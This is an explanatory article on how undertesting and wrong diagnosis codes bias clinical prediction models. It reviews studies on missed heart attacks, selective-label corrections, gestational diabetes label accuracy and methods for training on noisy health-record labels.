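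Differences in testing may be larger between clinical groups than between racial ones. People with diabetes, for instance, have regular kidney tests. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) reports that a standard model of chronic kidney disease had an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.55 in patients without diabetes, where 1 would mean the model predicted the right number of cases. That figure depends on assumptions about undiagnosed disease.

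None of these studies measured harm from a model in use. The theory shows how undertesting could make a model less accurate for some patients, and the hospital data show differences in testing, but the size of any resulting harm is unknown. Chang and colleagues note that nobody can measure the gap in accuracy without knowing the patients' true diagnoses. The researchers knew who was ill in the simulation because they had simulated the patients, but to measure the gap, a hospital would need evidence about the patients its doctors chose not to test.

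## Estimating disease in untested patients

When doctors decide not to test a patient, later events may suggest what the test would have found. For example, someone sent home with an untreated heart attack may return within weeks in a worse state. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used such events to judge testing decisions in 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They looked for groups in which doctors tested too many people or too few, rather than trying to diagnose individual untested patients, which is harder.

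### Predicting who benefits from a test

The study covers catheterisation and the stress test, in which staff monitor the heart while exercise or a drug makes it work harder. Patients had at least one of these tests within ten days of 2.9 percent of visits. Of those tested, 14.6 percent then received a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers counted these cases as positive results, reasoning that cardiologists treat the blockages they find.

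They trained a model on the tested patients to predict a positive result from 16,405 pieces of information available at the start of the visit, such as past diagnoses, laboratory values and the main symptom. Among new patients, 1 percent of tests were positive in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55 percent in the tenth with the highest.

On average, testing cost $89,714 per year of life saved, below the researchers' $150,000 limit for good value. But 62 percent of the tests exceeded that limit, and testing the lowest-risk fifth of patients cost $1.35 million per year of life saved. Such overtesting wastes money and exposes patients to needless risk.

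Undertesting, which puts false labels into the data, is much harder to measure. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied 2,738 more positive results among untested high-risk patients. Doctors had found only 266 in the same part of the data. If the predictions were right, a developer who counted untested patients as healthy would mislabel about nine in ten cases.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausible, because doctors have information about a patient that the model lacks. They tested this idea with ECGs, which were available to the doctors but not included in the model's input. Adding the ECG tracings lowered the predicted risk for 97.5 percent of the patients who had one, including all of the highest-risk untested patients. A developer who filled in the missing results with the original model's predictions would have added many false heart attacks to the data.

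### Adverse events after the visit

The researchers therefore looked at what happened to untested patients in the next 30 days. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage confirmed by a troponin test. Under widely used clinical rules, a 2 percent risk of such events is a reason to consider testing.

Among all eligible untested patients, the event rate was 1.1 percent, so testing everyone would make no sense. But the rate was 15.6 percent in the 0.15 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk, and 6.8 percent in the next 0.75 percent. These figures may be too low, because the researchers could see nonfatal events only if the patient returned to the same hospital system.

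Adverse events do not prove a missed heart attack. The model's inputs included a separate prediction of adverse events in untested patients, so the model was partly built to find people likely to have them, whatever the cause. However, 4.9 percent of the highest-risk group had either confirmed heart damage or a dangerous heart rhythm, which are more specific signs of a missed heart attack than death is.

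Doctors might also have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for an invasive procedure. The researchers had already excluded people aged 80 or over, nursing home residents and patients with signs that a doctor suspected heart damage. They then looked only at untested patients who had not had an ECG either, a cheap and harmless test that doctors would order for anyone with a suspected heart attack, however frail. The highest-risk patients in this group still had an adverse event rate of 4.3 percent, more than twice the threshold. Frailty can hardly explain the missing ECGs, so doctors probably overlooked the risk in at least some of these patients.

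### Comparing shifts that test more and less

The strongest evidence comes from differences between shifts. The team on duty can affect who gets a test, because one triage nurse may tell the doctor that a patient is sweating while another may attribute it to the weather. In one comparison, a high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9 percent chance of a test if the shift was in the top tenth for testing, and 16.8 percent if it was in the bottom tenth. Patients don't choose their shift, so the comparison resembles a randomised trial.

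Overall, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts were no healthier afterwards. But in the highest-risk fifth, arriving on a high-testing shift lowered the risk of death within a year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

The direction of this effect is more credible than its size, which is hard to believe. If testing rates differed by only three percentage points, as on the Monday evenings, about four in five of the extra tests would have had to prevent a death. In a statistical model of the same shifts, testing rates for high-risk patients vary much more, from 5.8 percent in the lowest quarter of shifts to 32.3 percent in the highest. That would imply one death prevented for every ten or eleven extra tests, which is still a lot.

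The comparison assumes that high-testing and low-testing shifts receive similar patients and do not differ in any other way that affects survival. The first assumption looks reasonable because patients' predicted risk barely varied with a shift's testing rate. The second is harder to check because a team that orders more tests may also be more attentive in general. But more attentive care would probably have helped lower-risk patients too, and they did no better on high-testing shifts.

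Estimates of total undertesting vary widely. If the highest-risk fifth of patients had always been tested at the rate of the highest-testing quarter of shifts, the hospital would have done 15.6 percent more tests. If it had also tested every untested group of patients whose predicted risk made testing look cost-effective, the increase would have been 99.5 percent. But the second figure relies on the predictions that the ECGs had shown to be too high. Records of 4.4 million Medicare visits gave similar results, with undertesting equal to at least 17.9 percent of the number of patients tested.

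At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than patients without it. A model trained on test results, with untested patients counted as healthy, would therefore give too much weight to chest pain, as a model trained on ACS codes might. Discouraging testing would not fix this and could leave a hospital with more missed heart attacks in its training data. On low-testing shifts, doctors ordered far fewer tests for low-risk patients, but also 82 percent fewer for high-risk patients.

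### Training on tested patients, with and without weights

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's results show that the labels are incomplete but do not provide a corrected label for each patient. With enough data, a model trained only on tested patients will estimate risk correctly for everyone if two conditions hold. The features must include everything that both influenced the doctor's decision to test and is related to the disease, and doctors must test some patients of every kind.

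The second condition often fails because doctors use thresholds to decide whom to test. Suppose they order a blood culture for nearly everyone with a temperature above 38.5°C and almost nobody below it. A model trained on the cultures has hardly any examples of patients below that temperature, so it has to extrapolate from patients above it. The resulting estimates may be wrong, and the training data has too few patients below the threshold to check them.

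Reweighting is meant to make the tested patients represent all patients. Each tested patient is weighted by the inverse of their probability of being tested, so a patient from a group with a 50 percent testing rate counts as two people, and one from a group with a 1 percent rate counts as 100. The weighted data then have the same mix of features as the full population.

Weighting works badly when testing is very rare. If doctors randomly test 10 of 1,000 patients whose true risk is 10 percent, there is a 35 percent chance that none of the 10 is ill, and the weighted data will then contain no cases instead of 100. If two are ill, the weighted data will contain 200. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, note that the variance of such estimates can grow in proportion to 1/(*η*(1 − *η*)), where *η* is the lowest testing probability. That expression is 4 when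 *η* is 0.5 and about 101 when it is 0.01. Weighting cannot represent a kind of patient whom doctors never test, because the data contain no tested patients of that kind to weight.

Reweighting also fails if doctors use information that the model does not receive. Schubert and colleagues, whose ECG models ranked untested patients worse than chance, reproduced this failure in a simulation. They made 70 percent of cases undetectable from the model's input, though doctors often found them through other signs. As testing depended more on those signs, the model's AUROC in untested patients fell to 0.38. Weights based on the true testing probabilities prevented this drop below chance, but weights calculated from the model's input did not. Calculating the true probabilities requires the information that is missing from the data.

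Schubert and colleagues recommend choosing a different label. In the simulation, a model trained only on the detectable cases still ranked untested patients better than chance. This agrees with their real ECG data, where the models trained on heart attacks worked in untested patients and the one trained on unstable angina ranked them in reverse.

A model trained on all ACS had an AUROC of 0.52 in the same patients. Event rates were high among patients with the lowest and highest scores, which suggests that the model had learned both the true signs of a heart attack and the misleading pattern. Restricting the label avoids this, but the hospital then needs another way to find patients with unstable angina.

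### Giving untested patients soft labels

Chang and Wiens keep every patient in the training data and estimate the missing labels. Their method uses expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses. It has five steps:

1. Train a disease model on the tested patients only.
2. Train a second model on all patients to estimate each one's probability of being tested, from their features and their group, such as race or sex. This model then stays fixed.
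3. Give every patient a label. Tested patients keep their result, and untested patients get the disease model's current estimate, such as 0.30. This is a "soft" label because it can be any number between 0 and 1.
4. Retrain the disease model on all patients, using these labels and an extra penalty that depends on the probability of testing.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions stop changing.

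The penalty in step 4 has the largest effect on the outcome. Let *q* be a patient's soft label, *t* the estimated probability of a test and *y* the new prediction. For an untested patient, the model tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

−*q* log *y* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *y*) − *q* log(1 − *ty*).

The first two terms are the usual training loss, which is smallest when the prediction equals the soft label. The third term is the extra penalty, which grows as the prediction rises and grows faster when *t* is large. For a patient with a soft label of 0.30, the best prediction is therefore lower when testing is more likely.

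| Probability of a test | Best new prediction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 |

The penalty compares *ty*, the predicted chance of a positive result in the record, with the recorded 0. If doctors test 90 percent of such patients, a disease risk of 0.30 implies a 27 percent chance of a positive result, so the penalty lowers the predicted risk. If doctors never test them, the record would contain a 0 whether or not they were ill, so the predicted risk does not change.

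This reasoning is odd for a patient known to be untested, because the 0 was then certain. Chang and Wiens point out that the penalty would disappear for untested patients if the formula used the actual testing decision instead of the probability of testing. They keep the penalty because it lowers scores where testing is common relative to scores where it is rare, which should offset the bias against undertested groups. The penalty may also make medical sense, since doctors who test nine in ten similar patients but not this one may have seen something reassuring.

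The prediction of 0.24 becomes the soft label in the next round, so it could fall again. Tested patients with similar features limit the decline, because their real results stay in the data. A simple calculation shows where the process ends. Suppose two kinds of patient both have a true risk of 0.20, and doctors test 90 percent of one kind and 10 percent of the other, at random. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the three approaches give these estimates:

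| Approach | Often tested | Rarely tested |
|---|---|---|
| Untested patients counted as healthy | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Tested patients only | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Expectation-maximisation removes most of the difference caused by testing, but its estimates are too high because the formula counts each positive result twice. Training only on tested patients gives exactly the right answer here. The more complicated method can therefore be worthwhile only when data are limited, as they usually are when doctors test few patients of a certain kind.

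### Results in simulated and hospital data

Chang and Wiens first compared the methods on simulated patients, so they knew which patients were ill. In their main setting, doctors tested a quarter of the patients. One group had half as much disease as the other but was twice as likely to be tested. They repeated the experiment with many relationships between the features and the disease. They measured the gap between groups as the area between the two groups' ROC curves. This area is 0 when the model works equally well for both groups.

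| | Expectation-maximisation | Tested patients only |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUROC | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Lowest AUROC | 0.768 | 0.623 |
| Largest gap between groups | 0.060 | 0.083 |

Counting untested patients as healthy gave a median AUROC of only 0.657. Training on tested patients alone was usually the most accurate but sometimes failed badly, whereas expectation-maximisation never fell far below its median. A hospital can't know in advance which relationship holds in its data, so it might reasonably choose expectation-maximisation, accepting a slightly lower typical score to avoid the worst results.

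Lower accuracy does not fully explain the smaller gap. Among models with AUROCs between 0.825 and 0.875, the average gap was 0.028 for expectation-maximisation and 0.050 for training on tested patients. Among models with AUROCs above 0.875, the two methods' gaps did not clearly differ.

The advantage of expectation-maximisation depended on how many patients doctors tested, and which ones. Using only the tested patients was good enough when doctors tested most of them, while every method left large gaps when doctors tested very few. When doctors tested the sicker group more often, expectation-maximisation no longer reduced the gap more than the other methods. The simulation also followed the same assumptions as expectation-maximisation, which favoured it over methods designed for other kinds of error.

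In the second comparison, the models predicted which of 5,301 intensive-care patients from MIMIC would develop sepsis within the next eight hours. About 90 percent had had a blood culture, so Chang and Wiens treated the recorded diagnoses as correct. They then hid some of the diagnoses, using simulated testing rules based on a bedside sepsis score. Expectation-maximisation had a median AUROC of 0.620, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on the true labels and 0.593 for the next best method.

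Its median gap between Black and White patients was 0.105, and three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps. Two of those three ranked patients better than chance, while the third ranked them worse than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.342.

The result is encouraging but limited. An AUROC of 0.633 with the true labels is poor, so the methods had little room to differ. The simulated rules also left out what doctors notice at the bedside but don't record, the same problem that reversed the ECG models' rankings. Expectation-maximisation starts with a model trained on tested patients, so if that model ranks untested patients in the wrong order, the first soft labels will contain the same mistake.

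### Using what is known about the disease

*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) describes a model that accounts for what doctors know about a patient but don't record. Each patient has a risk score that combines recorded features with an unrecorded part, such as how ill the patient looks. The chance of being tested rises with this score, but it can also depend directly on features such as age or race. The researchers estimate the whole model at once.

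The data alone leave too many possibilities, so Balachandar and colleagues add two pieces of medical knowledge. One is the overall prevalence of the disease, taken from public health statistics. The other is that some features affect testing only through risk. For instance, a woman's height might be related to her risk of cancer, but two women at the same risk should be equally likely to have a mammogram, whatever their height.

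The researchers applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Over ten years, 51 percent had a mammogram, and 3 percent of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall prevalence at 2 percent, which implies that roughly 1 percent of the women without a mammogram had breast cancer.

Without the prevalence figure, the model's estimate of breast cancer risk first rose with age and then fell, which contradicts what is known about the disease. Britain invites women for screening from the age of 50, so younger women who have a mammogram usually have it for a special reason and are at unusually high risk. The prevalence figure prevented the model from assigning that high risk to all young women, and the estimated risk then rose with age.

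The researchers also had some evidence about untested women, because some of them attended a later visit. In the fifth with the highest predicted risk, 4.1 percent were diagnosed with cancer during follow-up, compared with 1.6 percent in the lowest fifth. The AUROC was 0.63, the same as among tested women and similar to that of established breast cancer risk models. But women who return may differ from those who don't, and some of the cancers probably developed after the original ten years.

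The prevalence figure comes from national statistics, which count diagnosed cancers and so also leave out women whose cancer nobody has found. The rate among volunteers in a research database may differ from the national rate. The figure limits only the total number of cases among untested women. The model's other assumptions determine which of them get a high estimated probability of cancer.

### Comparing groups when most cases are missed

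Sometimes it is enough to know how much more common a condition is in one group than in another. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson) estimates this ratio for violence by a partner, which doctors correctly diagnose in only about a quarter of cases. Its method, PURPLE, assumes that every recorded case is real, that within each group doctors are equally likely to recognise any case, and that patients with the same symptoms have the same risk in every group.

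The third assumption allows the method to separate risk from recognition. Suppose that, among women with the same injuries, 4 percent of those in group A and 2 percent of those in group B have the diagnosis. If their true risk is the same, doctors must recognise group A's cases twice as often. So if 1 percent of all women in each group have the diagnosis, the violence must be twice as common in group B. As with missing diagnosis codes, the true rates remain unknown, but the method needs only their ratio.

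Shanmugam and colleagues applied PURPLE to American emergency visits by adult women. They estimate that violence by a partner is 2.44 times as common among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, as among other patients. In data from the Boston hospital in MIMIC, the ratio was 2.65. The estimated rate of violence also fell as income rose, as in earlier research, but the uncorrected diagnoses showed no consistent trend. This difference suggests that doctors miss more cases among poorer women, and a model trained on the diagnoses would underestimate those women's risk.

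The assumptions are strong. Doctors are surely more likely to recognise violence in a woman with several unexplained injuries than in one with a headache, even within the same group. The same symptoms can also mean different risks in different groups, as with heart attacks in women and men. Shanmugam and colleagues prove that PURPLE underestimates the difference between groups if, for patients with the same symptoms, the risk is higher by a constant factor in the group with more cases. This guarantee still requires the other two assumptions.

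Before training a model on a set of labels, a developer could use PURPLE to check whether a group has fewer positive labels than it should. PURPLE does not produce better labels for individual patients, so it cannot replace expectation-maximisation or the breast cancer model.

### Why someone has to test the untested

Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients with identical records and find that 40 have the disease. Training only on tested patients assumes that the same share of the other 800 are ill, which would be 160. The records would look the same if 0 or 400 of them were ill, so a method that fits the data better cannot show which number is right.

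Researchers can check some of their assumptions. Shanmugam and colleagues, for example, compare PURPLE with a less restricted model and test whether its predicted diagnosis rates are correct in each group. If PURPLE fails either check, at least one assumption is wrong. But they acknowledge that passing both proves nothing about who is really ill. Similarly, simulations show only that a method works when patients and doctors behave as the simulation assumes.

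Adverse events and later diagnoses provide incomplete evidence about untested patients, because some missed heart attacks cause no further trouble within 30 days and some deaths have other causes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's comparison of shifts is more convincing because it includes tests on patients who might have gone untested on another shift, but it provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would test.

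To check directly, a hospital could offer the test to a random sample of patients whose doctors had decided against it. If 20 of 1,000 such tests were positive, the true share of these patients who would test positive would probably be between 1.3 and 3.1 percent. To compare two groups, the hospital would need about 3,800 patients in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2 and 3 percent.

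This is feasible for a blood test, but random catheterisation would be hard to justify, because the procedure involves radiation and can cause kidney failure or a stroke. A hospital could instead test only the patients whom a model rates as high-risk and doctors have not tested, since they are the most likely to benefit. That would measure how often the model's warnings are right, but not how many cases both the model and the doctors miss.

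Chang and Wiens recommend evaluating such models prospectively, for example by running them alongside doctors before they affect care. This would show which patients the model and doctors disagree about, but the hospital would still have to test some of those patients to find out whether the model or the doctor was right.

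## Gestational diabetes labels and methods for correcting wrong codes

Gestational diabetes is high blood glucose that first appears or is first detected during pregnancy. Doctors usually test for it at 24 to 28 weeks. They measure the woman's blood glucose after an overnight fast, then again one and two hours after she drinks a sugar solution. A model that predicted the result using data from the first antenatal visit, at about 12 weeks, could show which women need early care.

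*Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning* (Germaine et al., 2025) could measure label errors and their effect on such a model because the Coombe Hospital in Dublin recorded the diagnosis in two places. Midwives could select "diabetes developed during pregnancy" from a list in the electronic record. The diabetes team kept its own database and added each woman on the day the laboratory confirmed her diagnosis. The table covers 37,651 pregnancies from 2018 to 2022.

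| | In the team's database | Not in the database | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in the record | 3,388 | 771 | 4,159 |
| No diabetes in the record | 564 | 32,928 | 33,492 |
| Total | 3,952 | 33,699 | 37,651 |

With the team's database as the reference standard, the record had a sensitivity of 85.7 percent, a specificity of 97.7 percent and a positive predictive value of 81.5 percent. The errors almost cancelled out in the totals, so the rate of diabetes was 11.0 percent in the record and 10.5 percent in the database. But 1,335 pregnancies were listed as diabetic in only one of the two sources, or 28 percent of those listed as diabetic in either.

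The Coombe's record system doesn't store ICD codes, so these error rates may not apply to hospitals that use them. Nicklas, Zera and colleagues (2017), in *Patterns of gestational diabetes diagnosis inside and outside of clinical guidelines*, note that results from earlier studies differed substantially on how accurately hospitals report the condition.

### Errors in training and in testing

Germaine and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 79 features from the first visit. One version used the labels in the record, and the other used only pregnancies on which both sources agreed, which they call "validated". They left out 2020, when Irish hospitals replaced the glucose drink with quicker blood tests to shorten visits during the pandemic. Including that year would have trained the model on two definitions of the disease. The rate of diabetes in the Coombe's database fell to 7.7 percent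 in 2020, from 11.2 percent in the other years, but at Cork's maternity hospital it rose from 7.5 to 12.6 percent, according to *Impact of changes in gestational diabetes mellitus diagnostic criteria* (Neville, Foley and colleagues, 2025).

Besides the AUROC, the researchers report average precision, which is the positive predictive value averaged over all thresholds. A model that ranked the women at random would have an average precision of about 0.12, the share of the women with diabetes.

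| Training labels | Test labels | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Validated | 0.817 | 0.451 |
| Validated | Validated | 0.817 | 0.450 |
| Validated | Record | 0.814 | 0.395 |

Errors in the training labels did not affect the model's ranking, as the label-noise equation predicts for small, constant error rates. Errors in the test labels lowered measured average precision by 12 percent, so the model appeared to perform worse than it did.

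The small drop in AUROC suggests that the errors were not random, since random errors at these rates would have lowered it to about 0.76. The model must have assigned high risk scores to the women who were labelled diabetic only in the record. Midwives may have chosen the wrong entry mainly for women with risk factors, or some of these women may have had diabetes but been missing from the team's database. Germaine and colleagues acknowledge that the database may contain omissions.

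The study also left the disputed pregnancies out of the validated data instead of correcting their labels, so the validated training and test sets both lacked the 564 confirmed cases that the record had missed. If those women differed from the others, for example by having fewer appointments, the model could do badly for them without affecting the scores in the first two rows.

### Which kind of error did more damage

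The researchers then added errors at random, changing up to 90 percent of the positive labels, the negative labels or both. The model gradually became less accurate as errors in the training labels increased, and false positive labels harmed its performance more than false negative labels did.

Much of this difference comes from how rare the disease is. The validated data had 3,188 pregnancies with diabetes and 24,373 without. Changing 10 percent of the positive labels to negative creates 319 errors, which make up only 1.3 percent of the resulting negative labels. Changing 10 percent of the negative labels to positive creates 2,437 errors, which make up 43 percent of the resulting positive labels.

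When the researchers added false positives to the test labels, the AUROC fell steadily, but average precision fell and then rose. If 90 percent of the healthy women are labeled positive, 91 percent of all the labels are positive, and even a random ranking has an average precision of about 0.91. Average precision therefore can't be compared between test sets with very different shares of positive labels.

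Germaine and colleagues suggest that errors in less than about 5 percent of a dataset may not noticeably affect training. That limit would be unsafe for a rarer disease. At Stanford, for example, codes and charts disagreed about acute coronary syndrome in only 0.31 percent of visits, but more than a quarter of the positive labels were wrong.

### Correcting a prevalence estimate

A hospital that only wants to know how common a disease is doesn't need a correct label for every patient. It can review a sample of charts, estimate the sensitivity and specificity of the codes, and correct the total. Suppose that 6 percent of patients have the code, the sensitivity is 0.60 and the specificity is 0.99, so 1 percent of healthy patients have a false code. Solving the label-noise equation for the true prevalence gives

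true prevalence = (0.06 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01) = 0.085, or 8.5 percent.

In a population of 10,000, this means 847 people are ill. Of these, 508 have the code, and so do 92 healthy people, so 600 people have the code in total.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The formula is undefined if ill and healthy patients are equally likely to have the code, because the denominator is then zero. It can also give a negative prevalence, which is impossible. If the specificity were 0.93, for example, 7 percent of healthy patients would have the code, so the estimate would be negative if only 6 percent of all patients had it. Such a result means that the assumed error rates don't fit the hospital.

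When a disease is uncommon, a small error in the specificity has a large effect on the corrected prevalence. In the example, a specificity of 0.98 would lower the estimate to 6.9 percent, and a specificity of 1 would raise it to 10 percent. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to an HIV survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) had a positive rapid test. The corrected prevalence is 2.4 percent with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to almost 10 percent. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which another study estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

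*Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies* also warns that measuring specificity requires very large samples, especially for rare diseases, and provides formulas that use other measures instead. Multiplying the share of coded patients by the positive predictive value and dividing by the sensitivity gives the same answer here: 0.06 × 0.847 / 0.60 = 0.085. The hospital still has to measure sensitivity, which takes more work. In the example, a reviewer who read the charts of 500 patients without the code would find only about 18 missed cases.

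### Correcting a model's loss

Developers can use the same error rates while training a model. Training reduces the loss, a penalty that grows as the model's predictions move away from the labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to correct the loss when the error rates are known.

In "forward" correction, the model predicts the probability of disease, and the software converts it into the probability of a code before comparing it with the label. With the error rates above, a predicted risk of 0.30 becomes 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.187. If 18.7 percent of similar patients have the code, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.30, their true risk.

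"Backward" correction reweights each label. A patient with the code counts as 1.68 ill patients minus 0.68 of a healthy one, and a patient without it counts as 1.02 healthy patients minus 0.02 of an ill one. Over many patients, these weights produce the same average loss as the true labels would. Forward correction worked better in the researchers' experiments on images and text. Backward correction can produce negative losses, and its weights become extreme when labels contain little information.

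When error rates are constant and data are plentiful, correcting the loss changes the scale of the predicted risks but not their order. A developer could get the same result after training by subtracting 0.01 from each predicted probability of a code and dividing the difference by 0.59. Patrini and colleagues expect their correction to help more when data are limited.

They also propose a way to estimate the error rates without checking any labels. The method finds patients whose features leave no doubt that they have the disease, and takes the share of those patients with the code as the sensitivity. In hospital data, however, coders probably miss the most obvious cases least often, so this estimate would be too high. Even in the researchers' own tests, estimating the error rates was the weakest step.

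### When the error rates differ between patients

Both the prevalence formula and the loss corrections can fail when coding accuracy varies between patients. In the earlier two-group example, coders caught 30 percent of the cases in group A and 80 percent in group B, or 51 percent overall.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the code | 6% | 12% |
| Corrected with the overall sensitivity | 12% | 23% |
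| Corrected with each group's own sensitivity | 20% | 15% |
| True prevalence | 20% | 15% |

Using the overall sensitivity raises both estimates but leaves them in the wrong order. Edwards and colleagues therefore recommend estimating error rates separately for each group, which requires enough checked charts from each one. The developer also has to know which groups are coded differently. If coding differs between clinics but the developer estimates error rates by age, the estimates may stay in the wrong order.

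Tjandra and Wiens (2023), in *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, use a small set of patients with checked labels to learn how the error rate depends on the patients' features, and then train on the whole dataset. On several datasets, their method ranked patients better than existing methods and reduced bias. Its success depended partly on whether the checked patients were representative. The researchers tested it on errors they had added themselves to labels they treated as correct.

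### Training without checked labels

Yang, Triendl and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing label noise for electronic health records*, assume that the developer has no checked labels at all. They trained a neural network on 22,737 emergency visits in Portsmouth to predict the result of a COVID-19 test from blood tests and vital signs. Before training, they changed between 10 and 40 percent of the positive labels to negative, and 0.5 percent of the negative labels to positive. They then tried three methods from image recognition:

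- Label smoothing replaces the labels 0 and 1 with less certain values, such as 0.1 and 0.9.
- Mix-up trains the model on blends of two patients. If 70 percent of the blend comes from an infected patient and 30 percent from an uninfected one, its label is 0.7.
- Neighbour consistency adds a penalty when the prediction for a patient differs from those for similar patients, in this case the ten nearest.

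These methods make it harder for the network to memorise a label that doesn't fit the general pattern, but they don't find or correct the wrong labels. For instance, if an infected patient has a negative label but the model predicts high risk for most of the patient's neighbours, the neighbour penalty raises the patient's predicted risk despite the label.

Label smoothing worked worst of the three. The table compares ordinary training with neighbour consistency, using AUROCs on the original test labels.

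| Test patients | Ordinary, no added errors | Ordinary, 40% of positives changed | Neighbour consistency, no added errors | Neighbour consistency, 40% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Birmingham | 0.858 | 0.823 | 0.858 | 0.846 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.922 | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.929 |
| Oxford, first wave | 0.843 | 0.805 | 0.845 | 0.842 |
| Oxford, second wave | 0.868 | 0.830 | 0.878 | 0.863 |

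With ordinary training, losing 40 percent of the positive labels lowered AUROC by about 0.03 to 0.04, and neighbour consistency prevented most of that loss. When the researchers changed only 10 percent of the positives, neither method was consistently better. The benefit also depends on the measure. At the highest error rate, neighbour consistency lowered the area under the precision-recall curve in Birmingham (from 0.352 to 0.331) and in Oxford's first wave (from 0.122 to 0.090).

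### Finding and relabelling suspected errors

The method in Li, Luo and Aickelin (2025), *Dynamical Label Augmentation and Calibration for Noisy Electronic Health Records*, does change labels during training. It relies on the fact that neural networks usually learn common patterns first and memorise exceptions later. Early in training, a wrong label therefore tends to have a high loss. The method has four steps:

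1. Train the network on all the recorded labels for a while.
2. Within each class, such as "died" or "survived", fit two overlapping curves to the patients' losses, one for labels that are probably right and one for labels that are probably wrong.
3. Call patients "certain" if their loss is below the average of the low curve, "hard" if it is above the average of the high curve, and "uncertain" if it is in between.
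4. Keep the labels of the certain patients, ignore those of the hard patients, and blend the labels of the uncertain patients with the model's own predictions.

For example, suppose an uncertain patient has a recorded label of 0, the model's prediction is 0.8, and the curves give the label a 30 percent chance of being right. The new label is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The method recalculates the losses and labels as training continues. It also creates extra training examples by stretching and compressing the certain patients' records in time.

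Li and colleagues tested the method on two hospital datasets and 13 standard time-series datasets, using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. With half the labels changed at random, the method's average F1 was 0.68, compared with 0.48 for ordinary training and 0.64 for the best existing method. With 10 percent changed, the new method scored 0.831 and the best existing method 0.829. Removing the relabelling step lowered the score by only about 0.02 when 30 or 50 percent of the labels were changed.

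The researchers say the method still needs improvement when errors are few or when one class is much rarer than the other, both of which are common in health records. Their version of F1 gives more weight to the larger class, so some competing methods scored 0.86 on one of the hospital datasets even though they put every patient in the same class.

### From artificial errors to real ones

These methods should work best against isolated mistakes, because a wrong label then stands out from those of similar patients. But if a clinic rarely records a disease, most of its ill patients have the label 0, and so do their nearest neighbours, so the neighbour penalty would reinforce the error. Li and colleagues' method would probably keep the wrong labels too, because a model learns a consistent coding habit early and the loss stays low.

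The same method could also remove correct labels from unusual patients. A model trained mostly on typical cases may classify a woman who has a heart attack without chest pain as healthy. Her correct label would then have a high loss, so the method might ignore it or move it towards "healthy".

Li and colleagues tested errors that depended on the patient's features. Their method had its clearest lead on these errors, with an F1 of 0.74 against 0.69 for the best competitor when 40 percent of the labels were wrong. But a formula generated the errors, and they may not resemble those made in a real hospital. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ten methods on seven medical image datasets and found that performance fell substantially under high and real-world noise. Hospital records could provide a similar test. The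 Coombe has two labels for the same pregnancies, so researchers could train on the record's labels and check whether each method moves disputed labels towards the diabetes team's diagnosis.

### Right on average, wrong for unknown patients

Even a perfect population-level correction doesn't show which patients have the wrong label. In the prevalence example, the developer can calculate that 339 of the 9,400 patients without the code are ill, but can't identify them from their codes.

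In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in five clinical datasets. They treated the existing labels as correct, changed some positive labels to negative, and compared ordinary training with backward correction based on the true error rates. The table shows logistic regression results for the lung cancer data with 40 percent of the positive labels changed.

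| | Ordinary training | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 43.0% | 31.1% |
| Wrong predictions among those that look right | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| "Regret" | 19.7% | 19.7% |

Regret is the share of patients whose predictions the developer misjudges as right or wrong. (The paper defines the middle row as a share of all patients, but the figures are consistent only with a share of the predictions that look right.) The corrected model made far fewer mistakes, but regret did not change. Nagaraj and colleagues call the result a "lottery of mistakes" because any patient with a negative label could be mislabeled.

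Regret stays the same almost by definition. The researchers prove that its expected value equals the rate of label errors, which no training method can change. Its size also depends on the data, in which about half the patients were positive. In the prevalence example, where 8.5 percent of patients are ill, only 4.3 percent of the labels are wrong. Still, a doctor who knows only that a model is right on average can't tell whether it is right about a particular patient.

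Nagaraj and colleagues propose flagging the patients most likely to be affected by label errors. Their software uses the label error rates to generate many plausible sets of true labels, trains a model on each set, and counts how often each patient's prediction differs from the plausible label. In a dataset on shock, with 20 percent label noise, they withheld predictions for the 40 percent of patients with the most disagreement. The prediction error rate for the rest was 6.6 percent lower than when they withheld an ordinary model's least confident predictions. But the method assumes the developer knows the label error rates. This test also used the noisy labels of the test patients, which a hospital wouldn't have when predicting a future diagnosis.

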